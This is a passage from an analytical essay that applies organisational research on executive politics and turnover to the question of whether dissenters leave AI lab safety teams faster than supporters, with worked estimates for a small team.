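*Selection or Socialization?* (Hudson, 2025), a second study of executives' politics, came to a different conclusion about hiring. It followed political donations by executives at 823 American firms from 2000 to 2022. Teams under strongly partisan chief executives became more alike and moved further towards one side. Executives already on the team gradually moved towards the chief executive's position, though the change was detectable only after several years of working together. Strongly partisan chief executives were no more likely than others to appoint people who shared their politics.

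The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. People probably don't often change their party registration to please a colleague, so registration records mostly show who joins and leaves the organisation. Executives, however, may donate to the chief executive's favourite candidates because doing so has become normal. Hudson says that executives may change the politics they express while their private convictions stay the same.

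Hudson's results suggest that safety staff's stated views could move towards their leaders' even if a lab hires without regard to opinion and no more dissenters leave than supporters. But the results also suggest that this happens slowly. At a company that doubles in size every year, most people joined too recently to have worked with the chief executive for several years, and many will hardly have met him.

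Party politics is also an imperfect comparison because people can avoid it at work more easily than they can avoid a disagreement over the lab's strategy. A Republican finance director can work happily with a mostly Democratic team as long as they talk about finance. But a safety researcher who opposes the lab's strategy has it decide what she works on and when her tests have to be finished. Disagreeing about strategy might therefore push people out faster than disagreeing about party politics. It might also lead to more argument, and so to more honest changes of mind.

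### Whether uniform teams do worse

The studies that linked homogeneity to better performance are evidence against Schneider's warning of decline, but they don't show which caused the other. Success might just as easily make teams uniform, because people tend to stay at a company that is doing well, and a company with many applicants can be choosy about fit.

Some evidence also supports Schneider. In an early version of their study, Fos and colleagues compared how share prices moved when executives left with what the rest of the market would have predicted. Shareholders lost substantially more when the departing executive's politics differed from the team's, with losses of $238 million in those cases. Fos and colleagues inferred that political similarity among top executives is probably not in shareholders' interest. However, executives whose politics differed were also more likely to have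 been forced out. Investors may have sold their shares because they took a sudden dismissal as a sign that the company was in trouble, whatever the executive's politics.

The positive studies shouldn't reassure a lab much. Colleagues who agree can probably make decisions faster and finish more evaluations in a year, which would raise their score on any ordinary measure of performance. But that score wouldn't show whether they would notice if the lab's whole plan stopped making sense.

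### What to expect of a safety team

These studies suggest that, absent other information about a lab, we should expect exit to have a fairly modest effect. If a lab's safety team was evenly divided three years ago and dissenters left at the rate of the dissimilar bank executives, departures alone would have raised agreement with the lab from 50% to 57%. At the oil company, the effect on most traits was close to zero. The retention ratio of 4.3 in the invented team of 30 is far above the 1.3 implied by the study of bank executives.

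Fast growth makes the expected effect even smaller. On a team that doubles every year, selective exit at the bank executives' rates would raise agreement from 50% to only about 53%. The results of Oh and colleagues also suggest that hiring would matter more than exit.

High pay could also weaken sorting by giving dissenters a reason to stay. Jackson and colleagues similarly expected the banks' presidents and chairmen to put up with more disagreement because they had more to gain from the company's success. Differences from teammates explained 6% of the variation in who left among the less senior executives and 2% among the most senior, but the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

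On a small team, chance can matter more than any of this. Suppose 14 people leave an evenly divided team of 30 for reasons unrelated to their opinions. More than a quarter of such teams would still end up with at least 10 of the remaining 16 people on one side. That is a shift of 12 points or more, larger than the typical effect of selective exit in the bank study. A rise in agreement from 50% to 63% on one safety team would therefore give an outsider no good reason to suspect that the lab was losing its dissenters faster than its supporters.

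Sorting could still be stronger at AI labs than at banks or oil companies, because safety researchers' opinions of their employer's strategy bear directly on their work and they can easily find other jobs. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes, so the effect could be large or small.

Evidence about a particular lab should also count for more than the average across other organisations. The bank and oil company studies don't outweigh what the people who left OpenAI in 2024 said about their reasons. But the studies give an outsider reason to doubt that selective exit explains why safety staff agree with the strategy at a lab that hardly anyone has left.
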